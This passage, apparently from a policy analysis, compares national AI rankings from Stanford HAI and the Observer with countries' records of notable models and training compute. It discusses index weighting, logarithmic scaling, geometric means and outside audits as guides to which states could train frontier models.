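| United Kingdom | 3rd | 4th | 1 |
| India | 4th | 17th | Not on the chart |
| United Arab Emirates | 5th | 10th | Not on the chart |
| France | 6th | 6th | 1 |
| South Korea | 7th | 5th | 5 |
| Germany | 8th | 9th | 0 |
| Japan | 9th | 11th | Not on the chart |
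| Singapore | 10th | 3rd | Not on the chart |
| Israel | Outside the top ten | 7th | Not on the chart |
| Canada | Outside the top ten | 8th | 1 |

Stanford HAI's chart shows only selected places, including Hong Kong, whose one model is not counted in China's 30. The counts on the chart add up to 89, but Epoch AI catalogued 95 models, so some countries not shown may have produced one or two. Germany's zero is more certain, because Europe had two models and France and the United Kingdom account for both.

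A ranking orders a pair of countries correctly if it places the one that produced more models higher. Among the pairs in each top ten that produced different numbers of models, Stanford's order is right for 28 of 34 (82%) and the Observer's for 30 of 36 (83%), if the missing countries count as zero. Guessing would be right about half the time. But 17 of the correct pairs in each ranking involve the United States or China. Among the other eight countries, Stanford's order is right for 11 of 17 pairs (65%) and the Observer's for 13 of 19 (68%).

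Most of the errors involve a few countries. Four of Stanford's six wrong pairs involve India or the UAE, and four of the Observer's six involve Singapore. The percentages are also sensitive to small changes, because most of the counts are zero or one. If India had produced one notable model in 2025, Stanford's 65% would have been 74%.

Stanford's ranking gets the harder test because its data predate the models by two years. The Observer's index appeared late in 2025 and partly describes that same year. Stanford's newer edition, covering 2024, ranks South Korea higher, at fourth, which fits the record better, but also ranks India higher, at third, which fits it worse.

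The rankings do better at narrowing down the list of possible producers. The Observer ranks 93 countries, and its top ten includes all six countries with at least one model on the chart. Stanford's top ten includes all but Canada. However, the world's ten largest economies include all but South Korea, so a GDP table would have done as well as Stanford's ranking.

### The size of the training runs

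Training compute is a more useful guide to who can train a frontier model than a count of models, which doesn't reflect how large they were. LG AI Research produced four of South Korea's five notable models. China's DeepSeek also produced four, but its models were much closer to the frontier. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data by year and region, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

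Epoch AI tracks models above two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above the higher one poses "systemic risk". Passing the lower one is weak evidence of breakout capacity. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 10,000 times as large. An archived Our World in Data list of countries that have passed the lower threshold includes Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Ukraine, but not Taiwan or Sweden.

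The next table gives one large training run for each of seven countries. Some countries may have done larger runs without publishing the details. The Swiss and South Korean figures are calculated from the developers' parameter and token counts, with the same approximation as for India's Sarvam 105B.

| Country | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Stanford rank for 2023 | Observer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
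| United States | GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 1st | 1st |
| China | ByteDance's Doubao-pro | Above 10^25 | 2nd | 2nd |
| France | Mistral's 2024 model | 2×10^25 | 6th | 6th |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | 6×10^24 | Outside the top ten | 12th |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B | 4×10^24 | 5th | 10th |
| South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 | 3×10^24 | 7th | 5th |
| India | Sarvam 105B | About 7×10^23 | 4th | 17th |

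Stanford ranked India fourth, the UAE fifth and France sixth for 2023. Training compute puts them in the reverse order, with France's run about five times as large as the UAE's. The Observer's index matches the compute order for these three, but it ranks Switzerland below several countries with no published run as large as that of Apertus, a model Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer.

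The United Kingdom is missing from the table because its largest training runs are hard to separate from Google's. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google, whose computing power is mostly outside Britain. If Britain left an agreement and Google then withdrew its chips, DeepMind's record would show that Britain had the engineers, but not that it could repeat the work without those chips.

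### What past models can show

Stanford's score includes notable models as an indicator, so the comparison partly tests the score against itself. In the 2024 edition, notable models have an effective weight of 3.7%, and three indicators for foundation models add another 3.7%. This overlap is too small to explain the result for the top two countries, because the United States would still lead China by more than 22 points if it lost all 7.3 points from these indicators and China lost none. The Global AI Index has a similar overlap, because it also counts large models in its research and development scores.

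The record also changes quickly for countries with few models. Fattorini and colleagues report that Germany produced the fourth-highest number of notable models in 2023 but none in 2025, though it still had its engineers and computing centres. The American count fell from 61 to 50 over the same period, while the country's stock of AI chips grew several times over. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the counts for the two years aren't strictly comparable, but a country's count can clearly fall without its capacity falling.

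A state's record of past models can also understate its current capacity. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by mid-2025 it had trained Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time. It could do this because it had money and could hire experienced people and buy chips from Nvidia. A state with all three could break out without a long record of earlier models. A state that had trained its models on rented chips, as the UAE did with Falcon, might be unable to repeat the work despite its record.

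Stanford HAI reports that several leading developers no longer disclose their models' size, training data or training time, so outsiders have to estimate the largest training runs from indirect evidence. Public data would not include a secret run until someone discovered it.

### How one input compensates for another

Below second place, the rankings match the record poorly, partly because they average their inputs. In an average, a high score on one input can compensate for a low score on another. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the OECD and the European Commission in 2008, illustrates this with two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four, so both average 6.

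The *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ratio of two weights in an average shows how much of one indicator can replace a given amount of the other. Weights therefore set the trade-offs between indicators, even if index builders think of them as statements of importance.

In Stanford's 2024 ranking, the two supercomputer indicators, number of machines and total speed, have a combined effective weight of 8.8%. Suppose one country has 1% of the leader's level on each, and the lowest-scoring country has almost none. The first country scores about 1 out of 100 on both indicators. If it raises both to 10% of the leader's level, its total score rises by only 9 × 0.088, or about 0.8 points. Yet a training run takes a tenth as long, if the machines are suitable for AI and the country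 can link them.

| Change | Points gained | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers rise from 1% to 10% of the leader's | 0.8 | Falls to a tenth |
| Supercomputers rise from 10% to 100% of the leader's | 7.9 | Falls to a tenth |
| The government publishes a national AI strategy | 4.4 | None |

Publishing a strategy adds 4.4 points only if at least one of the 36 countries lacks one. Otherwise, the indicator's highest and lowest values are equal and it can't separate the countries. A country would also gain 4.4 points by raising both supercomputer indicators from 1% of the leader's level to 51%.

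The score can also favor an arrangement of chips that is worse for training. A country that adds all its new chips to an existing machine, the best arrangement for a training run, raises only the speed indicator and gains about 0.4 points for a tenfold increase. To gain the full 0.8, it has to spread the chips over ten times as many machines.

The first two rows of the table also show a problem that no choice of weights can solve. Both changes cut the training time to a tenth, but one is worth ten times as many points as the other. Min-max normalisation rewards each additional chip equally, while the time saved depends on the ratio between the new stock and the old one. A logarithmic scale would fix this:

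indicator score = 100 × log(country's chips ÷ fewest chips) ÷ log(most chips ÷ fewest chips)

On a 100-point logarithmic scale, if the leader had 10,000 times as many chips as the lowest country, every tenfold increase would add 25 points and every doubling about 7.5. The same gap in points would then mean the same ratio of training times anywhere on the scale. Countries with no chips would have to be assigned a small positive value, because zero has no logarithm.

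Other index builders already use logarithms. The Global Innovation Index, which ranks economies on innovation in general, applied them to 11 of its 78 indicators in 2025 because a few economies had extreme values. For another 23, it used winsorisation, which replaces the most extreme values with the next-highest one. Winsorisation is sensible when an extreme value may distort an average, but on a count of AI chips it could give the United States and China the same score as the country in third place, removing the difference that matters most.

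### Changing the weights

A reader interested in breakout can use Stanford's sliders to try to build a better ranking. One reasonable setting gives the infrastructure and research pillars a weight of 10 and all the others 0. It counts only the two supercomputer indicators in infrastructure and only notable models in research, so half the score comes from computing power and half from models. A stricter setting uses computing power alone.

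The table applies both settings to newer figures, the November 2026 TOP500 and the notable models of 2025. It treats the lowest value of each indicator as zero and counts countries missing from the chart as having no models. The ranges come from the estimates of Germany's and Italy's shares of the TOP500.

| Country | Computing power and models | Computing power only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 |
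| China | 41 | 21 |
| Japan | 12 | 25 |
| Germany | 11–13 | 22–25 |
| Italy | 8 | 15–17 |
| United Kingdom | At least 4 | At least 6 |

The ranking improves on the default in some ways. Countries no longer gain from strategies, social media posts or courses in English, and India's conference citations no longer lift it to fourth place. The gap between the top two and the rest is also wider, which matches the record of large training runs.

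But the stricter setting puts Japan and Germany ahead of China, which is plainly wrong. Giving more weight to computing power makes the ranking less accurate, because the TOP500 is missing Chinese and company machines. Adding notable models puts China back in second place, but South Korea gets only five points for its five models. It would need more than seven points from supercomputers to catch Japan, which had no notable models on the chart.

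Better data would improve the rankings far more than better weights would. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* links to an open database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where AI chips are. Stanford's sliders don't let users replace its supercomputer indicators with shares of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. With that change, China would score about 14 on this measure and stay in second place.

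### A geometric mean

Another possible fix is to combine the scores with a geometric mean, as Saunders tried in the FNTV index. Strength in one area then compensates much less for weakness in another. In the handbook's example, the country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 would get 2.1, while the balanced country would still get 6.

If the pillar scores were multiplied together, with Stanford's weights as exponents, a country whose infrastructure score fell to a tenth of its former level would lose about a third of its total. Most countries would lose much less under an ordinary average, but a third is still a mild penalty for a change that could make a training run ten times as long. The method would also penalise the wrong weaknesses. The country with the worst gender balance scores 0 on Stanford's diversity pillar, so its total would be 0 even if it had more AI chips than any other country.

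A geometric mean therefore makes sense only if every input is essential, as chips, electricity and engineers are for a training run. Lagüera González and colleagues found that neither the averaging formula nor the treatment of missing data heavily influenced the results of the Global Innovation Index. Economies that do well on one part of that index tend to do well on the others, so few have a severe weakness that an arithmetic mean would hide. But AI chips are much more concentrated, and countries such as Singapore and Denmark can score well on other measures without having many chips.

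### Outside audits and ranges for each rank

A single rank doesn't show how much it depends on the publisher's choices. The Global Innovation Index handles this better than the AI rankings do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has audited the index for 15 years in a row, and the results appear with it.

For the 2025 audit, Lagüera González and colleagues recalculated the ranking of 139 economies 5,000 times. Each time they drew new pillar weights at random within set limits, chose between an ordinary and a geometric mean, and either left missing values out or estimated them by one of two methods. They reported the range that contained 90% of the results for each economy. For 85 economies, the range was less than ten places wide. Brunei's was 33 places wide, so its published rank of 88th is very imprecise. The auditors advise readers to check these ranges before concluding that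 an economy has risen or fallen since the previous year.

No AI ranking appears to publish an outside audit of this kind. The method paper for Stanford's 2024 edition mentions "thorough robustness checks" but reports no results, and Tortoise described its tests of the weights only in general terms. The OECD (2026) has published a technical paper for its new OECD.AI Index, which uses 28 indicators to assess how OECD members carry out the OECD's recommendation on AI. The paper documents how the OECD fills gaps, sets weights and combines the indicators, so outsiders have much of what they would need for an audit. The Joint Research Centre audits indices at their developers' request. Its *JRC Statistical Audit of the 2025 Network Readiness Index* covers another digital ranking, so an AI ranking would be a natural addition.

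*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) recalculates the Global AI Index under many different sets of weights to see how much each country's rank changes. It also replaces the weighted average with a Choquet integral, a formula that assigns weights to combinations of indicators as well as to single ones. Two overlapping indicators can then count for less than the sum of their weights, and two that are useful only together can count for more. This formula could suit a measure of breakout capacity, because chips are useless without electricity, but neither it nor the reweighting makes up for poorly chosen indicators.

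A published range would probably change how people read the middle of Stanford's table. South Korea scored 20.48 points for 2023. If the other countries' scores had stayed the same, 2.5 more points would have put it fifth, and 2.5 fewer would have put it tenth or below. For comparison, mentions of AI in parliament alone have an effective weight of 2.6%.

Even a narrow range would show only that a rank changes little when the method changes. Dubey and Chakraborty built an index from AI patents per person, venture capital as a share of GDP and the IMF's preparedness score. Their alternative methods produced almost identical rankings, with correlations above 0.99. But the index contains no measure of AI chips, so its stability is no evidence that it can identify countries able to train a frontier model. Lagüera González and colleagues similarly say of their own work that statistical soundness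 is necessary but not sufficient.

### The case for broad scores

Defenders of the rankings can reply that a count of chips is too narrow. A country with skilled people, money and good institutions can buy chips, but no country can train a frontier model without people who know how to use them. On this view, broad scores measure long-run potential, so judging them by a single year's models is unfair. Fattorini and colleagues found that the United States and China stayed in the top two from 2017 to 2023, with Britain and India in a fairly stable group behind them, as one would expect if the scores reflected strengths that change slowly.

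South Korea is a good example for defenders of the rankings because it had the companies, engineers and money before the chips. It ranked fourth in Stanford's tool for 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 of its newer chips to the country's government and four of its companies, with at least 50,000 for each buyer. If each chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, a buyer could use 50,000 of them to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 116 days, once they were in a single cluster.

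WITSA argues that governments can buy some strengths, including computing power, and that countries are becoming more alike in these. In its index, the scarce strength is the ability to form AI companies, which averages 30.6 out of 100, compared with 62.8 for data. Countries that score well on it also tend to score well overall. The rise of xAI fits this argument.

The claim that countries are becoming more alike in computing power is hard to reconcile with the large American lead in AI chips. WITSA's correlation also doesn't show that new companies cause a country's other strengths, since rich countries may have more of both. xAI built its cluster in the country with the most chips, where no government stopped it from buying more.

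The rankings' defenders have a stronger case over five or ten years than over one. A country with money and talent can keep buying chips while exports continue, but after breaking an agreement it may have only the chips it already holds.
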